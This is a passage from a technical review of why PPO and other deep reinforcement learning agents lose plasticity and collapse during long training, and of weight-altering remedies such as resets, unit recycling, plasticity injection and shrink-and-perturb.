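An older explanation concerns Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes in nearly all of these experiments. Dohare, Lan and Mahmood showed in 2023 that PPO's performance can collapse if training goes on long enough. They traced the problem to Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, which discount old values at different rates.

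For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. While the gradient is constant, this quotient is 1. The usual decay rates are $\beta_1=0.9$ for the gradients and $\beta_2=0.999$ for the squares, so the average of squares reacts about a hundred times more slowly. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what happens if a gradient suddenly becomes $k$ times larger after a long steady period. On the $n$th step after the jump, the quotient is

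$$u_n=\frac{\beta_1^{\,n}+k\,(1-\beta_1^{\,n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{\,n}+k^2(1-\beta_2^{\,n})}}$$

For a very large $k$, the first step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2 times the intended size. The ratio peaks at about 6.6 on the twelfth step and is still 3.2 on the hundredth. A PPO agent with 4 epochs on Atari takes 16 steps per batch, so a single jump could inflate the updates for several batches. PPO is also prone to such jumps because every new batch brings new advantages and a new reference policy. Ellis and colleagues measured substantial increases in gradient size in practice.

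Dohare and colleagues proposed making the two decay rates equal. The numerator of the formula is then a weighted average of 1 and $k$, and the denominator is the square root of the average of their squares, with the same weights. An average never exceeds the square root of the average square, so the quotient is at most 1 however large the jump.

The remedy has had mixed results. Moalla and colleagues tried equal rates of 0.9 and, separately, clearing both averages before each batch. On Atari, both changes reduced the size of the features, raised the rank and kept the policy closer to its limits, but they did not reliably prevent the collapse, and agents did poorly on Gravitar. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) describes a PPO driver that became unstable after about 600,000 steps. With equal rates of 0.99, it learned much faster but still collapsed, though this was a modest project that tested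 one task. Ellis and colleagues measured scores rather than collapse. They trained agents for a billion steps in Craftax, a survival game. Scores with equal rates did not differ significantly from scores with the usual ones, and clearing both averages was far worse than leaving them alone. Their own method, which keeps the averages and resets only Adam's step counter at each new batch, did better than ordinary Adam.

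The Adam account and the feature account are compatible. Oversized weight changes could push pre-activations to extremes, and collinear features would then spread each change across all states. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced the collapse of PPO with Adam on several MuJoCo tasks and found that the divergence between each new policy and the previous one grew during training, so the trust region failed here too. Limiting the size of the weights kept the divergence small. But an agent can collapse without the mismatch in Adam's decay rates, so Adam is at most one contributor.

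### When the policy loses its randomness

In robot control, the policy usually outputs a mean action, and the agent samples its actual action from a normal distribution around that mean. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets how much the agent explores, and it tends to shrink during ordinary training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shrinkage is a main cause of PPO's collapse on such tasks.

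The log probability density of an action $a$ contains the term $-(a-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The slope of this term with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, or about $1/\sigma$ in size for a typical action, which lies about one $\sigma$ from the mean. Its curvature is $1/\sigma^2$ in size. When $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become ten times larger and the curvature a hundred times larger, so a learning rate that was safe before may overshoot. A smaller shift in the mean is also enough to reach the clip limit. For an action one $\sigma$ above the mean, moving the mean about $0.2\sigma$ towards it brings the ratio to 1.2.

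Grieco and colleagues proved lower bounds of this kind for PPO's clipped objective under fairly mild conditions. They then tested the bounds on a simulated robot arm by resetting $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Each reset changes $\sigma$ but not the network's weights, so any simultaneous change in the gradients must come from $\sigma$. Over 30 seeds, gradient size grew as $1/\sigma$ raised to a power slightly above 1, and curvature grew as $1/\sigma$ raised to a power of about 2.

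Their most informative experiment uses Slippery Ant, a four-legged robot on ground whose friction changes every 2 million steps. Standard PPO eventually collapses on it. Dohare and colleagues had earlier found that setting Adam's two decay rates equal delays the collapse and that adding an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, prevents it. Grieco and colleagues repeated those runs with 100 seeds and recorded $\sigma$, which nobody had reported. It collapsed along with the reward in standard PPO and stayed much higher in the methods that worked. They then ran standard PPO but forced $\sigma$ to follow the same course as in the successful runs, and the agent performed about as well as the ones with the L2 penalty. When they instead let $\sigma$ shrink as usual and reduced the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$, the smaller steps prevented the collapse but did not restore the ability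 to adapt, and the reward stalled slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000.

The effect carried over to a physical robot arm. After training an arm to reach targets, Grieco and colleagues locked one of its joints and continued training. Agents whose $\sigma$ they had reset to 1 adapted far better than agents with an entropy bonus or no help. On the real arm, the reset policy averaged a reward of 0.045 over 50 target positions, and the others averaged about −0.01. They tested only one policy per method on the real arm, the one with the median score in simulation.

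This finding is compatible with the Atari results, in which collapsed agents were almost maximally random, because the two concern different policies. An Atari agent's policy has no $\sigma$. Grieco and colleagues also studied the rank of the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, which describes its curvature, rather than the rank of the features. But a narrow distribution and collinear features both let a small change in the weights cause a large change in the action probabilities, which a trust region should prevent. Moalla and colleagues also saw collapse on MuJoCo, whether or not the standard deviation depended on the state. How much of that collapse came from $\sigma$ is unclear, and an experiment that matched $\sigma$ while tracking feature rank could settle it. Grieco and colleagues write that the standard deviation alone can fully explain why several remedies work. They have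 a strong case for Slippery Ant, but the claim cannot be true of PPO in general, because Atari agents collapse without a $\sigma$.

### Noise in the environment

Randomness can also come from outside the agent. In the Atari experiments, the only outside source was a 25 percent chance that the game repeated the previous action, and real sensors and motors are noisier. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added controlled noise to the observations and actions of three simulated bodies. They trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience, so their results are only indirect evidence about PPO.

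The plasticity score is the fraction of error that a copy of the network removes in a fixed number of steps when trained to match the network's current outputs plus small random offsets. A network that cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8. Basing the targets on the network's own outputs keeps the test about equally difficult throughout training, so scores from different times are comparable.

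On the harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid, noise sped up the loss of plasticity. On the easiest, a two-legged walker, noise could help preserve plasticity, much as it sometimes prevents overfitting. Most of the loss came early in training. Methods that preserve plasticity gave a larger advantage as observation noise increased, but not as action noise did. In the most difficult settings, the main problem was instead that the critic's value estimates diverged. This comes from bootstrapping on stored experience, so it may not happen to a PPO agent. It seems more likely that noise would also do the most harm on hard tasks in PPO, but this would need to be tested.

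### Larger networks and normalization

Moalla and colleagues studied small networks, with only two layers of 64 units on MuJoCo. None had normalization layers, weight decay or memory. Many newer agents use normalization, most often layer normalization, which rescales each input's signals within a layer to a fixed mean and spread. Layer normalization acts directly on the growth of pre-activations that precedes the collapse, so one would expect it to help.

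The effect of reusing data extends beyond the original experiments. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, trained PPO on ten Atari games and found that 8 or 16 epochs per batch gave lower scores than 4. Doubling the number of parallel copies of the game fully offset the drop in score from using 8 epochs instead of 4. With more copies, the feature rank rose and fewer units went dormant. Even at a fixed batch size, 128 copies playing 8 steps each did better than 8 copies playing 128 steps each, which suggests that variety in the data matters as well as quantity.

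*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) explains such results without mentioning features. It treats all of PPO's updates on one batch as a single step, and shows that learning can stall when this step is too large. Using more parallel environments or a tighter clip limit fixes this. Although the paper addresses scores that plateau rather than fall, it suggests that fewer epochs or more data could help for reasons unrelated to rank.

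The closest test of PPO in a modern setting uses legged robots. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walkers on thousands of steps collected in parallel and induced the trust-region collapse by raising the number of epochs from 5 to 10. They compared plain networks with SimBa, which combines layer normalization with shortcuts around each block of layers. In healthy runs on three robots, the effective rank of SimBa's features was about 17 to 24 higher, yet the two designs earned similar rewards. The higher rank accompanied smoother motion, both in simulation and on a real four-legged robot, though Tommaselli and colleagues do not claim that it caused the smoothness.

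A larger network can still collapse. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that making plain networks deeper increased the share of dormant units, lowered the rank and made returns collapse, as gradients shrank on their way through the layers. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large actors needed both normalization and shortcut connections to avoid collapse. Those actors had deterministic policies, which PPO does not use.

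Layer normalization can almost eliminate dormancy, at least in critics. In 32 matched pairs of SAC runs, *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) found that the median share of dormant units at the end of training was 0 with layer normalization and 83 percent without it. Rank also fell much less with layer normalization. But keeping units active does not always preserve performance. *R2R2* (2026) describes an agent with layer normalization that did worse with 20 updates per environment step than with one, and that recovered when an added penalty reduced the redundancy among its features.

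For PPO, *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that normalizing the layers reduced variation in performance or raised scores, especially when combined with a fixed length for the last feature vector. The same changes did not help SAC. The kind of normalization also matters. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit using statistics from the whole batch, made reward collapse when *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) added it to PPO. It makes the network's outputs slightly different in training and evaluation, so the policy that collects the data drifts away from the one that training improves. On a graph of the score, this collapse looks the same as one caused by degenerate features, but it starts with the mismatch between the two policies and can happen without the features degenerating first.

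The same symptoms appear in larger plain networks, and layer normalization removes many of them. The evidence for normalizing PPO actors is mainly better scores and higher ranks, and much of the evidence on dormant units comes from critic networks. To show whether normalization prevents the collapse in these actors or only delays it, researchers would need long runs with many epochs that track pre-activations, rank and probability ratios together.

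## Whether more training can bring a collapsed agent back

Moalla and colleagues describe the collapse of their PPO agents as unrecoverable. That word can stand for four claims of very different strength.

The claim that a collapsed agent cannot recover has several versions. The weakest is that continuing the same training from the collapsed weights does not restore the agent. A stronger version is that changing the settings, such as lowering the learning rate, using fewer epochs per batch or resetting the optimizer, would not restore it either. A still stronger version is that altering the weights directly, for instance by adding noise or replacing some with fresh random ones, would also fail. The strongest is that no copy saved before the collapse could replace the agent, which is true only if no copy was saved or every copy is already too damaged to train on.

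The PPO experiments mainly test whether continuing the same training restores a collapsed agent. As collapsed agents kept training, their networks typically stopped changing. The Q\*bert agent that collapsed at the start of its run kept a trivial feature rank, even though it had more live units than the worst Phoenix agents. Moalla and colleagues deliberately left out remedies that reset or add units, and they used their interventions to prevent collapse, not to rescue collapsed agents. Their results therefore don't show that altering a collapsed agent's weights directly would fail to restore it.

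Even when more training can't bring an agent back, engineers can usually return to an earlier version because they save checkpoints. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) mention an example from outside reinforcement learning in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*. The training of PaLM, a large language model from Google, diverged in a way they call irrecoverable, and its engineers rolled back to an earlier checkpoint. More of the same training would not have saved the run, but the engineers could still continue the project from the checkpoint.

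### The argument, premise by premise

According to one argument, more of the same training cannot help a collapsed agent because its collapsed features leave little gradient that training can use. A batch can then hardly improve the PPO objective, so the agent goes on playing badly.

The main evidence for the premise about gradients is the rise in capacity loss, the error that remains after a copy of the network trains on random targets. Moalla and colleagues ran this test with the learning rate and minibatch size from training, but with a fresh optimizer and no rewards, so neither stale averages in Adam nor scarce rewards during the test can explain a poor result. The test is therefore also weak evidence that changing some of the training settings would not bring a collapsed agent back.

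The test was short, though. On Atari, the copy made one pass over 36,000 steps of play. That is about 140 gradient steps, fewer than an agent training for 4 epochs per batch takes on nine ordinary batches. On the simulated robots, the copy took 250 gradient steps. A large remaining error therefore shows that a collapsed network learns slowly, but not that it can never learn. A high capacity loss also doesn't by itself ruin an agent. On Phoenix, the interventions lowered the median capacity loss, but some agents they kept from collapsing still ended with a higher loss than untreated agents that collapsed early.

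Evidence for the premise about the objective comes from the objective's value on the last minibatch of each batch. PPO rescales the advantages to average zero, and all probability ratios start at 1, so the objective starts near zero on every new batch and its final value is roughly what the updates have gained. In individual runs of Name This Game, this gain shrank towards zero around the collapse. A small gain is a sign of collapse only if the score is also low, because an agent that already plays as well as it can would show a small gain too.

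Robot-control agents with tanh units don't fit this pattern. After they collapsed, the objective fell far below zero instead of settling near it, so the updates left the policy worse on the batch than no update would have. The clipped objective has no lower limit when an action that did worse than expected becomes much more probable, which probably explains the huge negative values. In that case, the objective still has a strong gradient toward reversing the change, but either the saturated units fail to pass it on or the steps overshoot. These agents may be just as stuck as the others, even though their policies could still improve on the batch.

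The remaining premise, that a stalled objective keeps the score low, depends on the data. New experience could in principle give the agent something to learn from. But a PPO agent has to collect its own data, unlike a supervised learner, which receives data from outside. Once the agent's policy stops changing, it keeps collecting the same kind of experience, so the next batch is likely to be as unhelpful as the last.

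### When the whole last layer is dead

In the extreme case, all 512 units in the last hidden layer of a Phoenix actor output zero on every screen. Such a network has about 1.7 million weights, based on the layer sizes that Moalla and colleagues list. More training can change only its eight output biases, because the dead units leave every other parameter without a gradient.

Suppose two screens come up equally often. On one, a bomb is falling on the right and the agent must go left. On the other, it must go right. The correct move earns 1 and the wrong one 0, and for simplicity the agent has only these two actions. The biases give left the same probability $p$ on both screens, so the average reward is

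$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. An agent that could tell the screens apart would earn 1.

The PPO objective offers no way out. Start at $p=0.5$, where the correct move has a rescaled advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. If the biases raise the probability of left to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 for left and 0.9 for right. Over the four equally common combinations of screen and move, the objective is

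$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(1.1-0.9-1.1+0.9)=0$$

Without clipping, the gain on one screen cancels the loss on the other. Clipping limits the gain but not the loss, so if the probability rises to 0.6 and the clip limit is 0.1, the objective becomes −0.05. The objective is therefore highest when the biases do not change.

When one screen is more common, training the biases can improve the score a little after a complete collapse, up to the level of the best policy that ignores the screen. For example, if the bomb falls on the right 70 percent of the time, an agent that always goes left earns 0.7. A partial rise in the score therefore doesn't prove that the features are recovering.

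Even a single live unit could pass gradients to the convolutional layers and so change the inputs to the dead units. The worst Phoenix runs had no live units or almost none.

### What could still revive a unit

New inputs might activate a dead unit, but ordinary training is unlikely to supply them after a collapse because the agent keeps visiting the same kinds of screens. Someone could instead train the collapsed network on recordings of good play, though this would count as a changed setting and would fail if the units were also dead on the recorded screens.

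Momentum in the optimizer can also move a dead unit. Because Adam averages past gradients, a weight keeps moving for a while after its gradient has become zero. If the gradient was steady before that, the remaining movement adds up to about nine full steps:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.999}}\right)^{n}\approx 9$$

At the Atari learning rate of 0.00025, each weight moves by only about 0.002, but each unit in the last hidden layer has 3,136 incoming weights, and their combined effect can be large. But the weights keep moving in the direction they were already going, which may be the direction that killed the unit.

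Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step, also needs no gradient. Whether it revives a dead unit depends on how the unit died. The ReLU with a bias of −5 and weighted inputs that never exceed 3 stays dead if its weights and bias are halved, because the bias is then −2.5 and the weighted inputs never exceed 1.5. A ReLU with a bias of +1 and weighted inputs between −6 and −2 can recover. If decay shrinks its weights to a quarter but spares the bias, the weighted inputs lie between −1.5 and −0.5, and the unit is active again for some inputs. Tanh units benefit more reliably, because decay moves their pre-activations toward zero, where the slope is larger. The slope is practically zero at a pre-activation of 10 but 0.42 at 1. The PPO agents of Moalla and colleagues had no weight decay, so their collapse may have been harder to undo than in agents that use it.

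### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Joudaki and colleagues proved that gradient descent cannot leave certain sets of weight settings, because the gradient there always points along the set and never out of it. A network that enters such a set stays there, whatever task it is trained on next.

Frozen units create one kind of trap. If a unit is saturated on every input it receives, meaning that its slope is always zero, its incoming weights get no gradient and keep their values. If a network had only three weights and one was stuck at 4, training could move only within the plane where that weight equals 4. Because the plane is flat, a step of any finite size along it stays on it, whereas a step along the tangent of a curved surface would leave the surface.

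More gradient training cannot separate cloned units, which always have the same output and the same influence on the rest of the network. The gradient of a weight is the output of the sending unit times the error signal at the receiving unit. Both factors are equal for two clones, so they get the same updates and stay identical even as they change.

Earlier results of this sort required clones to have identical weights, but Joudaki and colleagues showed that a weaker condition is enough. For example, two sending clones can connect to two receiving clones with weights of 1 and 3 into one receiver and 3 and 1 into the other. Since the senders have the same output, each receiver gets four times that output, and each sender's outgoing weights also add up to 4. All four weights then get the same update, which keeps the sums equal. If every hidden unit in a large network belonged to such a pair,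 training could change the weights between hidden layers in only about a quarter as many independent directions as there are weights.

The theorem comes with conditions:

- Frozen units must be saturated on all inputs they meet, so a new input can free them.
- Clones must match exactly, and the optimizer must hold the same internal averages for each of them. The result then covers plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam.
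- Weight decay may break the symmetry between clones.
- Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, does break it, because it can silence one clone and not the other.

Normalization helps keep clones from forming but doesn't separate those that already exist. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam or changing the task won't free a network from an exact set of clones either. This is evidence that changing some training settings won't bring a collapsed agent back.

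But a network trapped in one of these sets can still learn within it. An agent with 40 frozen units in a layer of 512 may perform just as well as one with none, and the theorem implies a ruined policy only when the units still free to differ are too few for the task. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training ever reaches one of these sets exactly. If a network is only close to a set, training pulls it in when the loss rises on all sides of the set and carries it further away when the loss falls.

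Experiments by Joudaki and colleagues suggest that networks can easily escape many traps. They trained a simple network to classify images, then doubled its width by copying every unit and trained it for another 500 epochs. With plain gradient descent or Adam, the units and their copies continued to match. Adding random noise about 1 percent of the size of the gradient to a single step was enough to start them drifting apart, and stronger noise usually sped this up. Vision transformers, image networks of the same general design as language models, also escaped after a small disturbance but did not move very far. It is still unknown whether a network that escapes can then find solutions as good as a fresh network would.

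These results show that altering the weights can help cloned units, but they are weaker evidence about the Phoenix agents, whose units were dead. Clones need only a slight difference between them, which training can then enlarge. A ReLU whose highest pre-activation is −2 stays dead after a small nudge, and it receives no gradient that could revive it. Joudaki and colleagues also scaled their noise to the size of the gradient. An actor with a dead last layer has almost no gradient left, so this noise would be faint where the agent most needs it. Adding noise of a fixed size directly to the weights would be a better test.

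### How long a run has to stay down

To cause a collapse deliberately, Zhang and colleagues trained several algorithms on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and multiplied the learning rate by 10 for ten steps after 30 percent of the training. They then continued training as before. PPO, SAC and TD3 had similar scores before the spike, but PPO collapsed and did not recover. SAC and TD3, which both learn from a large store of past experience, continued without serious harm.

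A healthy score is thus weak evidence that an agent would survive a disturbance. The outcomes may have differed because, after the spike, SAC and TD3 could still learn from data recorded when they were running well, while PPO had only data from its damaged policy. This is a guess, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues did not measure feature rank or dead units, so it is unclear whether the PPO agent lost its features or only landed on a bad policy with its features intact.

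They call a collapse irreversible when the score falls more than two standard deviations below its earlier average and stays there for 100 steps. Even a small drop can meet this definition. If an agent averaged 5,000 with a standard deviation of 100, a drop to 4,790 would count if it lasted that long. And 100 steps is far too short to establish that an agent will never recover, whether a step means an environment step or a gradient step. A hundred environment steps is a tenth of one HalfCheetah episode, and a hundred gradient steps is less than a third of what PPO takes on a single batch at the MuJoCo settings of Moalla and colleagues.

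The runs provide better evidence than the definition. They lasted 1 to 3 million environment steps, so after a spike 30 percent of the way through, an agent had 0.7 to 2.1 million steps left to recover. An agent whose performance stays low for all of that time has failed to recover despite substantial further training.

The same consideration weakens another of their findings. When they varied the timing of the disturbance, agents often recovered if it came in the first 10 to 30 percent of training, while disturbances at 70 to 90 percent frequently caused collapses that they count as irreversible. But after a disturbance at 90 percent of a million-step run, only 100,000 steps remain, and some of those agents might have recovered with more time. Older networks may well be more fragile, but a fair comparison would give every agent the same number of steps after the disturbance.

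No finite run can prove that recovery is impossible, but a reasonable standard is to compare the collapsed agent with a fresh one. Both must use the same algorithm and settings so that the comparison tests the same training. If a new agent needs 500,000 steps to reach the old score and the collapsed agent is still far below it after 500,000 more steps, continuing is already worse than starting over. If the collapsed agent is still far below that score after several times as many steps, it's fair to call the collapse unrecoverable for practical purposes. Late recoveries are still possible, and in the Pong run that Lyle and colleagues saw recover, it would have been wrong to call the collapse permanent soon after it happened.

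### Whether the loss is inevitable

How much plasticity a network loses in the first place may depend on how abruptly its task changes. Liu and Mou point out that most experiments on plasticity loss switch tasks all at once, for example by giving every image a new random label. When they repeated such experiments with gradual transitions, most of the loss disappeared.

In one of them, a small network repeatedly had to learn new random labels for the same 5,120 images of handwritten digits. When the labels changed abruptly, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100 percent to the level of random guessing within 50 tasks, even though it had layer normalization. In the gradual version, Liu and Mou slowly spread each old label's probability evenly over all ten classes, then shifted it to the new label. For an image changing from label 3 to label 7, the target a quarter of the way through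 was 55 percent for class 3 and 5 percent for each of the other nine. Halfway through, it was 10 percent for every class, and after that the share of class 7 grew.

The network kept more plasticity when each transition between tasks was split into more steps. With abrupt changes, accuracy dropped markedly after about 20 tasks. Splitting each transition into two steps helped somewhat, and splitting it into 50 kept accuracy almost perfect, with only a minor loss after task 35. Using more steps also left fewer units dormant. A small language model learning a series of ciphers benefited similarly when its training data mixed a growing share of the new task with the old one.

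Liu and Mou's explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them. They proved this under strong assumptions. Each change must turn the old loss $f(\theta)$ into $f(W\theta)$, where $W$ is a matrix that barely changes the weights $\theta$. Every new task then has a solution that is close to the last one and equally good. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction around the best weights. A dead unit violates this condition, because small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the loss. The proof therefore explains how a healthy network might stay healthy, but gives no reason to expect gradual change to revive a collapsed one.

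A network can also lose plasticity when its task changes gradually. Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network on a task that drifted slowly, with input bits flipping one at a time. Under plain gradient descent, the network's feature rank fell and its errors grew over 2.5 million samples. Both trends reversed after they switched to a method that continually replaces the least useful units with new ones. Even slow drift may have harmed this network because it had less capacity than the one that generated its targets, and so had to keep relearning. The reversal is evidence that altering the weights can restore plasticity lost during ordinary training, but the experiment used a prediction task with no policy.

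The collapse of PPO agents on Phoenix is harder to explain if abrupt changes cause plasticity loss. The game's rules never change, and clipping discourages large changes in the policy, so the agent's data should usually shift gradually, yet agents still collapsed. Some of the changes may be abrupt, for instance when an agent first reaches a new wave of birds or when clipping fails. Liu and Mou tested only supervised learning, where the experimenter controls how fast the data changes. Their results are a good reason not to treat plasticity loss as inevitable in long training, but the idea still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning. One could train standard PPO on Slippery Ant and change the ground's friction gradually instead of all at once.

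## Interventions that restore learning, and what they cost

When continued training cannot restore an agent, engineers can change its weights directly. Most such methods replace old weights with new random ones. They differ in how much of the network they overwrite, and so in how much the agent has to relearn.

### What each method keeps

The simplest method is a reset. Nikishin and colleagues replaced some or all of an agent's layers with newly initialized ones at fixed intervals, but kept its replay buffer, the stored experience it learns from. They reset all of SAC's weights every 200,000 steps, and only the last layer of SPR, an Atari agent with a deeper network, every 20,000 steps. A full reset erases everything the network has learned, while a partial one keeps the features of the earlier layers. The agent can recover from either because the new weights train on the experience in the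 buffer. Periodically emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance. Across a set of simulated-robot tasks, resets that kept the buffer raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656.

Recycling replaces only the units that do almost nothing. ReDo, introduced by Sokar and colleagues, periodically finds the dormant units in every layer, draws new incoming weights for them and sets their outgoing weights to zero. This doesn't change the network's output if a ReLU unit was dead, and removes only a small contribution if the unit was nearly silent. The new incoming weights get no gradient at first, because the outgoing weights are zero. But the unit is now active on some inputs, so the outgoing weights start to learn, and once they are no longer zero, the incoming weights learn too.

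Continual backpropagation makes such replacements a routine part of training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, give each hidden unit a utility, which they update at every step:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A unit with output 2 and outgoing weights 0.5 and −0.1 has a current contribution of 2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.2. A unit with output 0.1 and weights 3 and 1 has a contribution of 0.4. The algorithm replaces the lowest-utility units in the same way as ReDo, but very slowly. At a replacement rate of $10^{-5}$, it replaces about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. New units start with zero utility, so the algorithm exempts them from replacement until they have had time to learn.

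This preserves most current knowledge but may erase knowledge the agent isn't using. Utility depends on recent data, so a unit that matters only for an old skill can score low and be lost. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address forgetting. Like the dormancy score, the utility formula can also miss a tanh unit stuck near 1, because such a unit has high utility if its outgoing weights are large.

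Plasticity injection keeps everything the network can do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* divides the network into an encoder (the early layers) and a head (the rest). It freezes the old head $h_\theta$ and adds two identical copies of a fresh one, of which only the first can learn:

$$h_{\theta}(z) + h_{\theta_1'}(z) - h_{\theta_2'}(z)$$

where $z$ is the encoder's output. Suppose the old head predicts a return of 12 and both new copies put out 3. The prediction is still 12. If training raises the first copy's output to 5, the prediction becomes 14. The number of trainable weights stays the same, but the network gets larger and slower to run.

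Injection does not immediately change the network's outputs, so it can also be used for diagnosis. In Phoenix, a DQN variant's score had stalled and injection doubled its final returns, so the network had probably lost plasticity. In Assault, another shooting game, injection made no difference. The agent was stuck at about 2,800 points because progress required an action it had not needed before, which is an exploration problem.

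Shrink-and-perturb changes every weight a little. In the notation of *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{init}}$ is a fresh random initialization and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. Ash and Adams proposed the method in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) for classifiers whose data arrive in batches. They noted that shrinking the weights of a ReLU network preserves the relative activations in each layer, so much of what the network has learned survives.

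Shrinking the weights hurts a policy that samples its actions more than it hurts a classifier. Ignoring biases, halving the weights in all five layers of the Phoenix actor divides its eight action totals by 32. If two totals differed by 4, the odds between those actions would drop from about 55:1 to 1.13:1. The most likely action stays the same, but the agent plays almost at random. A soft version avoids this sudden change by making a tiny change after every gradient step. With $\lambda = 1-10^{-6}$, a weight that received no gradient updates would take a million steps to shrink to 37 percent of its size, so training has time to compensate.

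### The walking ant

Dohare and colleagues compared four versions of PPO on Slippery Ant, the walking task in which the friction changes every 2 million steps. They chose friction values from 0.02 to 2.00, so the ant had to learn a new way of walking after each change. They ran each method 100 times. They also ran the task 30 times with constant friction for 50 million steps, instead of the usual 3 million.

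| Training method | Changing friction | Constant friction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | Did well until the first change, then got worse and worse | Improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed |
| Tuned Adam (both decay rates 0.99) | Much better, but declined after the first two changes | Similar pattern |
| Tuned Adam and L2 penalty | Mostly kept its ability to adapt | Declined less, but settled on a mediocre way of walking |
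| Tuned Adam, L2 penalty and continual backpropagation | Little or no loss | Kept improving to the end |

After 20 million steps with constant friction, the standard agent failed in every episode. Most of its units had gone dormant and its feature rank had dropped. Dohare and colleagues interpret this result as both forgetting and plasticity loss, since the agent forgot a good policy and then could not relearn it.

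The L2 penalty alone had to be strong to prevent the decline, and the small weights it produced kept the agent from committing to good behaviour. With continual backpropagation, a penalty a tenth as strong was enough. The combination also prevented the decline on two other simulated bodies, a hopper and a walker, while L2 alone did not fully prevent it on the walker. However, the results were sensitive to the replacement rate. Shrink-and-perturb was not markedly better than L2 on the ant, and in a preliminary test ReDo with L2 did worse than L2 alone.

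Replacing units may not add much to the L2 penalty, at least when friction changes. The original comparison scored agents while they sampled their actions, and an agent that samples with less noise can score higher even if its mean action is no better. When Grieco and colleagues had the final policies take their mean action instead, continual backpropagation earned about 20 percent less reward than L2 alone. They did not repeat the constant-friction runs, where continual backpropagation's advantage may still hold.

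An L2 penalty pulls every weight toward zero, including useful ones, whereas weight clipping changes only weights that exceed a fixed multiple of their initial range. In a layer with 64 inputs, for example, the initial weights might lie between −0.125 and 0.125, and a multiple of 3 would keep them between −0.375 and 0.375. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, agents with clipped weights kept improving on the simulated bodies where standard PPO collapsed, on average over 30 runs. Clipping also reduced the share of saturated tanh units. The multiple needs some tuning, since 3 worked best on most bodies but the ant needed 5. The published PPO results cover only tasks on which the standard agent declined, so it's unclear whether clipping would reduce performance on tasks where it doesn't.

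### Which remedies work with PPO

Many of these remedies first worked in agents with large replay buffers. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested them with PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. Their main tasks were CoinRun, a platform game, and a small maze with jewels to collect. Training lasted ten rounds, starting with 100 levels. Between rounds, they either shuffled the image pixels, replaced the levels with 100 new ones, or added 100 new levels to the old ones.

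In the maze, resetting only the output layer failed under all three kinds of change, and plasticity injection did worse than no intervention in all three. The CReLU activation function, which passes on both the positive and the negative part of each pre-activation, helped with new levels but not with shuffled pixels. The L2 penalty, both versions of shrink-and-perturb, and regenerative regularization, which penalizes the distance from the initial weights, were more reliable. These methods all kept pulling the weights back toward the kind of values they had at the start. ReDo also helped in some cases, but did worse than no intervention when levels accumulated. Results on CoinRun were similar.

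Layer normalization solved the problem on the training levels but not reliably on unseen ones. With shuffled pixels, the agent using it had a lower test score than an untreated agent. Combining layer normalization with soft shrink-and-perturb gave the best results overall. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent keeps discovering new rooms, soft shrink-and-perturb and regenerative regularization both raised the reward over 20 runs.

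Juliani and Ash suspect that the failed methods depend on the more uniform data that a replay buffer provides. Two of the failures may have a simpler explanation. The reset and the injection changed only the output layers, so neither could repair a dead or saturated hidden unit. The original injection experiments on Atari also added a fresh copy of the last hidden layer, so injection may have failed with PPO because it was limited to the output layers.

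Which network needs treatment may also depend on the algorithm. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) injected plasticity into either the actor or the critic of agents that learn robot control from images, and concluded that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main problem. In PPO agents trained on Phoenix, by contrast, the actor's features collapsed while the critic's rank was still high.

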